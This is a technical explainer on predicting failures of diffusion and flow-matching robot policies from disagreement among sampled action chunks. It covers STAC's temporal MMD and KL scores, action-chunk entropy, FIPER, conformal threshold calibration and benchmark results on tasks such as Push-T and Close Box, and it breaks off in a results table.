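# Predicting robot policy failures from disagreement among sampled actions

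## How these policies choose actions and how a failure score is used

A robot policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Most recent policies for handling objects are neural networks trained to imitate recordings of people operating the robot. They tend to work well in situations close to those recordings but can behave unpredictably elsewhere. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists object shape, lighting and the wording of an instruction among the changes that still disrupt even the largest policies, and argues that some failures will reach deployment however much data goes into training. Runtime failure prediction aims to detect such a failure while the robot is still working, ideally early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in. Many leading policies generate their movements partly at random, so one group of methods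 runs the generator many times and measures how much the results disagree.

Push-T is a standard test task for this. A robot with a round tool has to slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface onto a T-shaped target. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, count an attempt, or rollout, as a success if the block overlaps the target by more than 90% within 300 time steps. They provoke failures by changing the block's size and proportions beyond anything in the demonstrations. In a typical failure, the block ends up on the target but turned the wrong way. During each rollout, a monitor has to predict repeatedly, using only the observations and actions so far, whether the rollout will fail if the robot carries on.

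### From noise to an action chunk

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the kind of policy that Agia and colleagues monitor. Such a policy predicts a sequence of H future actions at once, called an action chunk. In the Push-T experiments, H is 16 and each action is a two-dimensional velocity for the tool, so a chunk contains 32 numbers.

Generation starts from 32 random numbers. During training, the network received demonstrated chunks with noise added and learned to estimate that noise. At run time the policy subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, over and over, until a usable chunk remains:

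$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here O is the current observation, A^k is the chunk with k rounds left, and ε_θ is the network's noise estimate. The factor γ sets how much of the estimate to remove, the last term adds a little fresh noise, and α rescales the result. α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule over the rounds. Agia and colleagues use 100 rounds. Chi and colleagues used a faster sampler on their real robots to cut the number of rounds to 10 and the delay to about a tenth of a second.

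Flow matching reaches the same end by a more direct route. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use it in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Their network learns a velocity field, which gives for every half-noisy chunk the direction in which it should move. Sampling follows that field from pure noise at τ = 0 to a finished chunk at τ = 1:

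$$A^{\tau+\Delta} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, O)$$

Sampling takes ten steps with a step size Δ of 0.1. For training, Black and colleagues mix a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε, as τA + (1 − τ)ε, and train the network to predict the mixture's velocity, which is its derivative with respect to τ, A − ε. (The paper prints ε − A, which has the wrong sign for its own sampling rule.) *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives both samplers with consistent signs, though its flow runs from 1 down to 0.

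In flow matching, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, whereas the diffusion formula above adds more at every round. This hardly matters for a monitor, because with either method B different starting noises give B chunks for the same observation, and a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. The chunks also share the work of processing the observation. On π0, one prediction takes 73 milliseconds on the robot's own computer: 46 for processing the images and the rest of the observation, and 27 for the computation that depends on the noise.

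### Replanning and the overlap

The robot usually executes only the first R actions of a chunk, then takes a new observation and generates a new chunk. In Push-T, R is 8. The chunk from step 0 covers steps 0 to 15, the robot executes steps 0 to 7, and the chunk from step 8 covers steps 8 to 23. Steps 8 to 15 therefore have two predictions, one from each chunk. These H − R shared steps are the overlap.

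The choice of R is a compromise. A robot that sticks to its plan for longer moves more consistently but reacts later to surprises, and Chi and colleagues found 8 executed steps best on most of their tasks. Settings differ a good deal between experiments:

| Task or robot | Source | H | R | Overlap | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (simulated) | Agia and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Close Box: two robots fold in a box's lids (simulated) | Agia and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
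| Push Chair: tuck a chair under a table (real) | Agia and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 12 | 256 |
| Stacking: pile up blocks (simulated) | Römer and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Pretzel: fold a rope (real) | Römer and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| π0 on robots running at 20 Hz | Black and colleagues | 50 | 16 | 34 | no monitor |
| π0 on robots running at 50 Hz | Black and colleagues | 50 | 25 | 25 | no monitor |

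Where two chunks overlap, the robot normally discards the older predictions. Black and colleagues tried blending old and new predictions early on, but this made the policy worse, so they went back to discarding the old ones. A monitor can use the discarded predictions without changing the robot's behaviour. This requires R to be smaller than H, because chunks that are executed to the end don't overlap, which leaves nothing to compare.

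### Why one observation can give very different valid plans

The tool has to go around the T before pushing it into place from below, and going left works as well as going right. Chi and colleagues show their policy going each way about equally often from the same position. Each way of acting is a mode, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal. Human demonstrations contain many such choices. A person may grasp an object from the side or from above, and the three blocks in the Stacking task allow six arrangements.

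Policies predict actions in chunks partly to handle this. If a policy drew each action separately, one might come from the left-hand route and the next from the right-hand route, and the tool would jitter in front of the block. Drawing 16 actions together keeps them on one route. But the sampler does not force consecutive chunks to take the same route. In Chi and colleagues' example, the tool stays on one side throughout a rollout, presumably because after a few steps to the left, the new observation makes the left-hand route much more likely. At the fork itself, two chunks sampled for the same observation can go in opposite directions and both lead to success.

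Distance between plans is a poor warning sign on its own. A useful score has to distinguish plans that split between two good routes from plans that are scattered, and both can be about equally spread out. If half the sampled plans pass 10 centimetres to the left of the block's centre and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, though every plan is precise. Plans scattered evenly from 17 centimetres left to 17 centimetres right have almost the same standard deviation, and many of them hit the block.

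A monitor can compute a failure score from either of two basic comparisons. It can compare the new plan with the old plan over the period where they overlap, which gives a temporal consistency score. Statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), the method of Agia and colleagues, does this with whole batches of action chunks from each moment, because two single draws may differ by chance. Or the monitor can compare samples drawn at a single moment and measure their spread, as Römer and colleagues do with action-chunk entropy (ACE). Either kind of score should rise in an erratic failure, where the plans keep changing or conflict with each other. Neither gives much evidence of a task progression failure, where the robot acts steadily but does not accomplish the task.

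### From a score to an alarm

The procedure is much the same for every failure score. At each replanning step, the monitor computes a score s. It combines recent scores into a total and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold γ.

Agia and colleagues add up every score since the start of the rollout. This running total captures small excesses that persist, such as a jitter too slight to notice in any single step. But it also grows with time whatever the robot does, and failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues add up only the last w scores, in a sliding window. When they compared the two rules, the running total was sometimes more accurate but raised alarms much later, and they concluded that it detected failures mainly by their length. In their tests, using the current score alone wrongly flagged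 most of the successful rollouts.

Engineers set the threshold using M successful rollouts collected before deployment. They use no failures because staging them can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection would cover all the ways a task can go wrong. Agia and colleagues use 50 successes per simulated task and 10 for the real chair. They discard by hand any success that looked bad, such as one that had jitter or damaged the box. They also tried calibrating on the training demonstrations instead of successful rollouts. False alarms rose sharply, which they attribute to the policy drifting into states that the human demonstrators never visited.

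The evaluation then treats failed rollouts as positives and successful ones as negatives. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts with no alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The real chair test had ten rollouts of each kind, so a monitor that flagged eight of the failures and one of the successes would have a TPR of 0.80, a TNR of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Plain accuracy can be high even for a useless monitor. The Close Box policy succeeds in 91% of rollouts under familiar conditions, so a monitor that never raised an alarm there would have an accuracy of 0.91 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

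Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout. The average covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a few early, obvious failures and misses the rest will look fast. Römer and colleagues divide detection time by the maximum length of a rollout and put it in brackets where the TPR or TNR falls below 0.4. They also propose timestep-wise accuracy, which works like balanced accuracy except that a caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. A monitor that catches every failure with no false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 1, but its timestep-wise accuracy is 0.75 if every alarm comes exactly halfway through the rollout and 0.50 if every alarm comes at the final step.

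All these measures use one label per rollout. An alarm at step 10 counts as correct if the robot fails at step 250, even if nothing was wrong at step 10. Agia and colleagues chose this deliberately, to avoid having to define when a failure begins in each task. As a result, a good TPR does not show that the monitor reacted to the cause of the failure.

### The conformal threshold

How high should γ be? Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, offers a rule. Take the highest total that each of the M successful rollouts reached (for a running total, simply the final value) and sort these M numbers. To keep the false alarm rate at or below δ, set γ to the

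$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the r-th smallest calibration score only if it falls in one of the top M + 1 − r places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most (M + 1 − r)/(M + 1). Because the rule uses the peak score over the whole rollout, this bounds the probability of even one false alarm during the rollout.

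With M = 50 and δ = 0.05, the product is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. The threshold is therefore the 49th smallest of the 50 scores, and the false alarm probability is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th score would raise this bound to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit.

With M = 10, the product is 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten scores. Only an infinite threshold would guarantee 5%, and a monitor using it would never raise an alarm. The best finite threshold is the highest of the ten scores, which gives a bound of 1/11, about 9.1%. A 5% bound requires at least 19 successful rollouts, and a 1% bound requires at least 99.

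Agia and colleagues also set their thresholds at the 95% level for the real chair, where they had ten rollouts, so the 5% bound cannot apply there. Römer and colleagues average their results over ten levels from 90% to 99%, but with a constant threshold, ten calibration rollouts can support only the 90% level. Their best-performing combined detector uses a threshold that varies over the rollout, and they say it has no such guarantee.

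Even with enough rollouts, the bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With 50 rollouts and the 49th-lowest score as the threshold, the true false alarm rate will exceed 5% for about 28% of calibration sets. With ten rollouts and the highest score as the threshold, it will exceed 20% for about one set in nine.

The guarantee also limits false alarms only on successes like those used for calibration. It does not cover a rollout that succeeds with a larger block or from an unfamiliar starting position, or a success with the kind of jitter that Agia and colleagues removed by hand. Nor does it ensure that the monitor catches failures. The proof does not depend on what the score measures, so a monitor that used random numbers as scores would satisfy the same bound. Only experiments can show whether disagreement between sampled actions separates failures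 from successes.

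## Measuring how much the plan changes between steps

At step 0 of a Push-T rollout, the policy already predicts the tool's velocities for steps 8 to 15. The right velocities depend on where the block will be by then, so a network that predicts them well must have learned, in some form, how the block moves when the tool pushes it. Agia and colleagues liken this to an internal world model, a learned simulation of how actions change the scene. If the block slides as it did in the demonstrations, the observation at step 8 fits the plan in the first chunk, and the second chunk should continue that plan. If the block is longer than any in training and swings round further than usual, the observation does not fit, and the new chunk will depart from the old one. They hypothesize that large departures correlate with failure later in the rollout.

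The score needs no recordings of failures and no extra network, and it works for any policy that samples overlapping chunks. It also depends on how the policy acts in a scene, whereas many detectors only measure how unusual the scene looks. For example, an oversized box is new to the policy, but if the policy handles it well, successive plans still agree and the score stays low. Agia repeated the hypothesis and the method unchanged in his 2026 thesis.

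Still, this argument only gives a reason to expect a correlation. A plan can change for a good reason, for instance when someone nudges the block and the tool has to go round it again. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which proposes a cheaper score of the same kind, notes that replanning also occurs in successful rollouts and that only persistent replanning suggests a failure. A policy can also predict its own next moves perfectly during a task progression failure. The score from Agia and colleagues caught fewer than half of these failures, which they leave to a separate monitor that watches the video.

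### From two batches of chunks to a running total

STAC turns the hypothesis into a number by comparing whole batches of plans. With the Push-T settings, the procedure is as follows:

1. At a replanning step, the policy generates B = 256 chunks of 16 actions from the current observation. The robot executes the first R = 8 actions of one chunk.
2. The monitor drops the first eight actions of all 256 chunks and stores the rest. Each stored piece covers eight time steps with two velocities per step, so it is a list of 16 numbers.
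3. Eight steps later, the policy generates 256 new chunks from the new observation. The monitor takes their first eight actions, which cover the same eight time steps.
4. The monitor computes a distance D between the old set of 256 lists and the new one.
5. It adds D to the running total and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the threshold γ.

A full Push-T rollout of 300 steps contains 38 replanning steps and therefore 37 comparisons, the first at step 8. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 3. If every distance is 0.05, the total is 1.85 at the end of the rollout and never triggers an alarm. If every distance is 0.15, the total passes 3 at the 21st comparison, which is step 168.

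The monitor can compare only some components of an action. Agia and colleagues leave out the commands that open and close the gripper, and advise dropping any component that is noisy or takes only a few discrete values. In Close Box, that leaves six velocities for each of the two arms over an overlap of 12 steps, or 144 numbers per sample. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which uses STAC as a baseline, compares only the position components. It also uses 128 samples in Push-T instead of 256. Results published under the name STAC therefore don't always come from the same calculation.

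The distance has to be estimated from a batch of samples because it is hard to compute exactly. An exact calculation would require the probability that the policy assigns to each possible set of actions in the overlap. For a diffusion policy, this means averaging over all the noisy intermediate versions that could have led to a chunk, and over all possible values of the actions outside the overlap.

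### Maximum mean discrepancy

The main distance that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two overlaps x and y on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

Identical overlaps have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth β determines how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are samples from the old batch and y and y′ are samples from the new one, the distance is

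$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over pairs. (Strictly speaking, this is the square of the MMD.) The first two terms measure how similar the plans within each batch are to each other, and the third measures how similar they are across the batches. If it makes no difference whether two plans come from the same batch or from different ones, the terms cancel.

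When each mode is tight and the modes lie far apart, the similarity is about 1 for two plans in the same mode and about 0 for two plans in different modes. If all the old plans and all the new plans pass the block on the left, D is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, D is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest value it can take. If both batches split evenly between left and right, two plans picked at random agree half the time, whichever batches they come from, and D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. So disagreement within a batch does not raise D as long as the next batch contains the same disagreement.

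For tight, well-separated modes, the formula reduces to

$$D = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where p_i is the share of old plans in mode i and q_i is the share of new plans in it. This makes it easy to work out what happens just after a fork. At the fork, half the plans go left and half go right. The robot executes eight actions of a left-hand plan, and from its new position nearly all plans go left. The shares have changed from (½, ½) to (1, 0), so D is ½, a quarter of the value for a complete reversal. With three equally likely options, choosing one gives ⅔.

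Yet in this example the block moved exactly as the policy predicted. The distance rises because the old batch covers every first move the policy might have made, while the new batch follows from the one move the robot made. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to keep the score low, contrary to what the world-model argument suggests. Römer and colleagues raise this as an objection to STAC, which they say typically gives high scores when a policy settles on one mode. Calibration partly compensates for this, because successful rollouts also contain forks, but it does so by raising the threshold, which makes real failures harder to catch.

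The same simplified case explains the choice of batch size. When a policy splits evenly between two modes at both steps, the true distance is 0, but the shares in two finite batches differ by chance. If the averages include each sample paired with itself, D averages 1/B for batches of size B, or about 0.03 for a batch of 32 and 0.004 for a batch of 256. Over 37 comparisons, the errors add up to about 1.2 with batches of 32 and 0.14 with batches of 256. Agia and colleagues found that tasks with more modes needed larger batches, and they used 256 samples for Push-T and the real chair but 32 for Close Box.

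D gets close to its maximum of 2 only if β is small compared with the gap between modes. In Close Box, β is fixed at one divided by the number of action dimensions. The other two tasks use the median heuristic, a standard rule that sets β from the median distance between samples. If the rule sets β to the median squared distance, a complete switch between modes gives a similarity of e⁻¹ (about 0.37) across the gap and a D of about 1.26. If the monitor also recomputes β at every step, D measures a shift only relative to the spread of the samples, so a tight bundle of plans that moves by a millimetre can score as high as one that moves by ten centimetres.

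### The two KL variants

Agia and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable samples are under the distribution they came from than under another one. It needs probability densities, which the monitor estimates by placing a Gaussian bump on each of the B samples and averaging the bumps. This is a kernel density estimate. With estimated densities p_old and p_new, the two variants are

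$$D_{\text{forward}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right], \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}\right]$$

The forward version is large when the new batch contains plans that were missing from the old one, and the reverse version is large when old plans have disappeared.

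The forward and reverse divergences differ greatly at a fork. Once the robot has gone left, the left-hand plans are twice as dense as before, and the forward divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The reverse divergence is much larger because half of the old plans lie on the right, where the new density is almost zero and the logarithm becomes very large. In Push-T and on the real chair, the difference is smaller because the width of the bumps grows with the spread of the samples, and wide bumps partly fill the gap between modes.

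In the experiments, the forward version did not work better, even though by this reasoning it should, since it stays small whenever the old batch already contained the new plans. In Push-T, all the statistical distances performed about equally well, and in Close Box the forward version raised the most false alarms of the three.

A KL divergence based on kernel density estimates can also come out slightly negative when the bumps are wide compared with the spread of the plans. Agia and colleagues calibrate on each rollout's final total, which is sure to be its highest only if no distance is negative. With a KL score, an engineer should therefore calibrate on each rollout's highest total instead. The MMD is never negative if its averages include each sample paired with itself.

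### Why comparing single chunks works less well

Comparing only the chunk the robot was following with the one it will follow next would avoid generating 256 chunks to execute one, but the result would depend partly on chance. The two chunks start from independent noise and can therefore land in incompatible modes, a problem that *SEAM* (2026), a paper on making VLA movements smoother, also describes. In the even split between left and right, comparing them gives a D of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, even though the policy's behaviour hasn't changed.

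Agia and colleagues tested a compromise, which they call the temporal non-distributional minimum. This nearest-sample score takes the unexecuted part of the previous chunk, generates B new chunks and measures the ordinary distance to the closest one:

$$s = \min_{b = 1, \dots, B} \lVert a_{\text{old}} - a^{b}_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

This method should tolerate several modes, because only one of the B new chunks has to resemble the old plan. It needs as many new samples as STAC but discards most of the information in them. In Push-T, it did worse than the best detectors that made no comparison over time. On the real chair, it caught seven of ten failures and wrongly flagged two of ten successes, while STAC caught eight failures and wrongly flagged one success. In Close Box, it caught every failure but also flagged 73% of the successful rollouts with unfamiliar boxes.

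The paper attributes this to multimodality: a policy with several modes rarely produces a chunk close to the previous one, so the score reacts too strongly to chance. This makes sense for Push-T but is less convincing for Close Box, which the paper classes as a task with little multimodality, and where the same score flagged only 3% of successes with familiar boxes. Another possible reason is that the raw distance has no upper limit. An unfamiliar box may shift all the plans a little at every step, and a running total of raw distances would grow with each shift, while a single MMD value cannot exceed 2.

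Whatever the cause, these results show that a poor comparison over time can be worse than none, but they do not rule out versions that need less computation. VLA-FAIL, for example, compares single chunks and smooths the score heavily over time to reduce noise.

### How far apart the two plans should be

In Push-T, Agia and colleagues varied R, the number of actions the robot executes before replanning. STAC caught 61% of failures with R = 2, 78% with R = 4 and 95% with R = 8. The true negative rate generally stayed above 95%, so STAC missed more failures at shorter intervals without raising fewer false alarms. The researchers attribute the missed failures to how little the scene changes within two steps. The policy receives almost the same observation twice and produces almost the same distribution, even in a rollout that is going wrong.

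This fits the hypothesis that the score rises because the block has not moved as the policy predicted, since the block needs time to move. But changing R also changes how the robot behaves, so the three percentages may partly reflect different kinds of failure. Chi and colleagues also found that an interval of eight steps was best for control in most of their tasks, so in Push-T the same interval happens to suit both control and monitoring. A robot that must react faster could keep a short interval and compare each batch with one from several replanning steps earlier, as long as the chunks still overlap.

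A longer gap is not always better. In fast or unpredictable scenes, successive plans may differ a lot even when the policy is not failing, so Agia and colleagues suggest reducing R in such scenes. They also suggest comparing fewer future steps if the last actions of each chunk vary too much.

Chunk length mattered less. With R fixed at 4, they tried chunks of 8, 12 and 16 actions, which overlap by 4, 8 and 12 steps. Accuracy was 93%, 93% and 98% in Close Box, and 90%, 80% and 85% on the real chair. They conclude that 16 is the best setting, but on the chair, chunks of 8 got one more rollout right out of 20 than chunks of 16.

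### The founding tests

Agia and colleagues published the first results for STAC in 2024, and other groups have since retested it. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for Push-T and the chair but replaced the running total with a sliding window. They measured a balanced accuracy of 71% in Push-T, far below the original figure, and 88% on the chair, slightly above it.

In the original tests, the researchers ran the monitors on recorded rollouts, so no alarm stopped a robot. They gave the policies three-dimensional point clouds instead of camera images because a 5% change in an object's size may hardly show in an image, and they wanted such changes to show clearly in the policy's input.

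In Push-T, with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations, STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%. The variance of the sampled actions did poorly because it was often high in successful rollouts too. A score based on how unfamiliar the observation was did quite well, but the authors attribute this to coincidence, since the unfamiliar scenes in this task happened to be the ones where the policy failed. It isn't obvious why the plans should be erratic in the typical failure, where the block already rests on the target, and STAC's running total may partly have reflected the greater length of failed rollouts.

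Close Box is a better test of the claim that STAC separates failure from mere novelty. Two mobile robots have 24 seconds to fold in the two side lids and the back lid of a box. The policy learned from 50 demonstrations by a scripted controller. It succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of familiar sizes and in 41% with unfamiliar ones. It tended to fail erratically, for example by driving an arm into the box or a lid. The table gives averages over three random seeds:

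| Score | Failures caught (TPR) | Successes left alone (TNR), familiar boxes | Successes left alone (TNR), unfamiliar boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| STAC with forward KL | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| STAC with reverse KL | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Nearest sample | 100% | 97% | 27% |
| Denoising loss | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Embedding similarity (CLIP) | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The embedding-similarity score uses the pretrained network CLIP to compute features of the current image, then measures how far they are from those in the calibration rollouts. It flagged every rollout with an unfamiliar box, whether or not the robots closed it. Two similar scores based on other networks also had a true negative rate of 0% on these rollouts. STAC with MMD left 93% of the successful rollouts with unfamiliar boxes unflagged, and its true negative rate across all boxes was 94%.

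The comparison may be a little unfair to the similarity scores. Agia and colleagues also added these up over the rollout, and an oversized box looks unfamiliar at every step, so the total was almost certain to pass the threshold. The denoising loss, which they also introduced, is a better baseline. To compute it, they add noise to the policy's own sampled chunks and measure how well the network estimates that noise. The loss involves no comparison over time, yet its overall accuracy in Close Box was 94%, against 96% for STAC. STAC's advantage was clearer in Push-T, where the policy has more modes.

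In Close Box with unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised its first alarm after 14.7 seconds on average, about 60% of the way through the time limit, which is not especially early. Agia lists this kind of limitation in his thesis, where he says the method aims to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them beforehand.

In the Push Chair test, a real one-armed mobile robot had to push a chair straight forward until its seat was under a table. The policy learned from only 15 videos of people doing this. The researchers varied the chair's starting position, and in typical failures the chair turned to one side. STAC, here with the reverse KL divergence, caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Output variance caught six failures, also with one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to rank the methods, since the 95% confidence interval for STAC's true catch rate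 runs from 44% to 97%.

Agia and colleagues believe that calibrating on the training demonstrations led to extra false alarms because the policy drifts away from the demonstrated states. If so, successive plans disagree more in an ordinary successful rollout than along a demonstration, and a policy can depart from its earlier plans fairly often and still finish the task. A high STAC total is a warning only relative to the level of disagreement that is normal for that policy on that task, so an engineer who retrains the policy or moves it to a new task has to collect new rollouts and set the threshold again.

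## Measuring how widely the sampled actions spread at one moment

STAC needs two batches of plans, one from before the robot moved and one from after. Römer and colleagues look for signs of failure in a single batch. They reason that an observation describes only the present, while the actions determine what happens next, so a coming failure should show up as plans that differ from one another. Such a score is available from the first observation of a rollout and also works when the robot executes every chunk to the end.

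Good plans can also differ, as at the fork in Push-T, so the score has to stay low when each plan clearly belongs to one of the options and rise when the plans don't separate clearly into options.

### Output variance and its record

The simplest measure of spread is the variance of the sampled actions, which Agia and colleagues used as a baseline in their 2024 tests. They computed it over as many chunks as STAC used and, as with STAC, summed it over the rollout. In Close Box, it raised few false alarms, with a true negative rate of 96%, but detected only 26% of the failures. On the real chair, it detected 60%.

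They blame multimodality for the score's poor results in Push-T, but that explanation fits Close Box less well because the policy has few modes there. The plans in Close Box may instead have been close together at each moment but changed from one moment to the next. If all plans go left at one step and right at the next, the variance is low both times, but STAC's distance reaches its maximum. This would fit STAC's 99% catch rate on Close Box. Any score computed from a single moment would share this weakness, however well it measures spread, and Römer and colleagues did not test theirs on Close Box.

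Variance has done better in at least one later test. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for VLAs, the variance of the gripper commands was the best score for π0 on unseen tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Agia and colleagues leave gripper commands out of STAC. A gripper command is close to a yes-or-no choice, and for a quantity with two values, variance and entropy rank situations in the same order because both rise as the samples split more evenly. Variance becomes a problem when actions can lie far apart.

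### Why variance mistakes a choice for doubt

Suppose half of the plans pass an obstacle at a distance d to the left of its centre and half at the same distance to the right. Within each group, the plans scatter with a standard deviation σ. The variance of the whole batch is

$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2 + d^2$$

With d = 10 centimetres and σ = 1 centimetre, the variance is 101 square centimetres. If the policy becomes less precise and σ triples to 3 centimetres, the variance rises to 109, an increase of only 8%. Most of the variance comes from the harmless distance between the routes, so a harmful loss of precision barely changes it.

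Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, studied another distance-based score, which compares two independently sampled versions of the same motion. They found that harmless choices between routes raised its false alarm rate by 1.57 percentage points on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus. The increase could be larger elsewhere, since the policies they monitored rarely split between routes.

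Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is, in bits. For two well-separated groups of equal size, it splits up differently:

$$E = 1 + E_{\text{within}}(\sigma)$$

The choice between left and right adds 1 bit of entropy however far apart the routes are, so the width of the obstacle has no effect. Tripling σ, which is the change that matters, adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Römer and colleagues argue for entropy because they observe that the options in demonstrations are usually discrete. If the policy has learned the task well, each sampled action should fall clearly into one of these options.

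### Action-chunk entropy

An exact entropy, like an exact STAC distance, would require probabilities that these policies do not provide. Action-chunk entropy (ACE) estimates it by counting:

1. Before deployment, the engineer finds the range R_d that the planned positions cover in the calibration rollouts, separately for each direction d. The cell size in that direction is αR_d, where α is a fixed fraction.
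2. At each replanning step, the policy samples B chunks. The monitor converts each action into a predicted position of the end effector, which is the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. If the policy outputs joint angles, the geometry of the arm gives the position.
3. For each future step i, the monitor lays a grid of cells over the B predicted positions and counts the number n_c in each cell c.
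4. It computes the entropy of these counts and adds up the results over the chunk:

$$\hat{E}_i = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{B}\log_2\frac{n_c}{B}, \qquad s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\hat{E}_i$$

5. It adds up the last w scores and compares the total with the threshold.

If the calibration plans cover 50 centimetres along a single direction and α = 0.04, each cell is 2 centimetres wide. In one batch of B = 32 positions, 16 fall into one cell and 16 into another whose centre is 40 centimetres away, so each share is ½ and the entropy is 1 bit. In a second batch, the 32 positions spread evenly over eight adjacent cells, so each share is ⅛ and the entropy is 3 bits. If every position lies at the centre of its cell, the variance is 400 square centimetres in the first batch and 21 in the second. Judged by variance, the first batch, a clean choice between two cells, is far more worrying than the second,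 but judged by entropy it is less worrying.

If the pattern were the same at all eight future steps of a chunk, the scores would be 8 and 24. In practice the early steps contribute less, because all plans start from the same position and separate gradually.

ACE still rises when a policy chooses between several precise options. An even choice between four options that each fit in one cell gives 2 bits, the same as an even spread over four neighbouring cells, because the formula does not depend on where the cells lie. A policy equally likely to choose any of three blocks scores 1.6 bits per future step, even if its plan for each block is perfectly precise. ACE therefore reduces the effect of multimodality without removing it, and the threshold has to allow for what remains.

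A single grid covering all future steps would have too many cells for the number of samples. In Stacking, eight positions in three dimensions make 24 coordinates, so even two cells per coordinate would give nearly 17 million cells for 32 samples. Moderately varied plans would almost all land in separate cells, and the entropy would be near its maximum of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Using a separate grid for each step avoids this but counts a single decision many times, so a choice between left and right, which contains one bit of information, can add 8 bits to the score.

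Römer and colleagues use positions because they want to measure uncertainty about the path the robot should take, and joint velocities can vary without affecting the task. They also tried complete poses, which include the gripper's orientation, and saw no improvement. With positions alone, however, ACE cannot detect when sampled plans move the hand to the same place but close it at different times.

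### Adding a novelty score

Even in successful rollouts, the sampled plans can vary widely for a while, for example where people demonstrated a movement in many slightly different ways. Römer and colleagues therefore combine ACE with a second score, which measures how unfamiliar the current observation is, and call the combination FIPER (failure prediction at runtime).

The novelty score uses random network distillation. A neural network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which is small for observations similar to the training data and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the images instead of the raw pixels, which filters out visual details that do not affect the actions.

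FIPER raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step. Neither an unfamiliar block nor scattered plans alone will trigger it. Every FIPER alarm is also an ACE alarm, so if ACE's threshold limits its false alarm rate to δ, FIPER's rate is also at most δ.

The headline results use a different threshold, which varies over the rollout:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma_t$$

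Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the calibration totals at step t, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen level, about 1.64 for 95%. This threshold can detect a score that is unusual for its step, such as high entropy when the robot should already be holding the block. It treats each step separately, which gives a successful rollout many chances to cross it, so it gives no guarantee for the whole rollout. It also assumes that successful rollouts progress at a similar pace. A robot that grasps the block on its second attempt is behind the calibration rollouts and may look abnormal.

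### Results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested both scores on three simulated and two real tasks. In Sorting, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of the same colour. In Stacking, they counted a rollout as a success once one of the three blocks was in the target area, because the policy rarely finished the whole stack. For Push-T and Push Chair, they used the rollouts that Agia and colleagues had recorded. In Pretzel, an arm must fold a rope so that it crosses itself three times.

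The researchers provoked failures by changing block sizes, target positions and the rope's starting position. They also twisted the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. A twisted rope looks normal at first and only springs back after the robot has laid one end down, so no detector could find the twist in the first image.

Calibration used 50 successes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows the results with the time-varying threshold:

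| Task | Test rollouts | ACE: TPR / TNR | ACE: balanced accuracy | FIPER: TPR / TNR | FIPER: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.66 |
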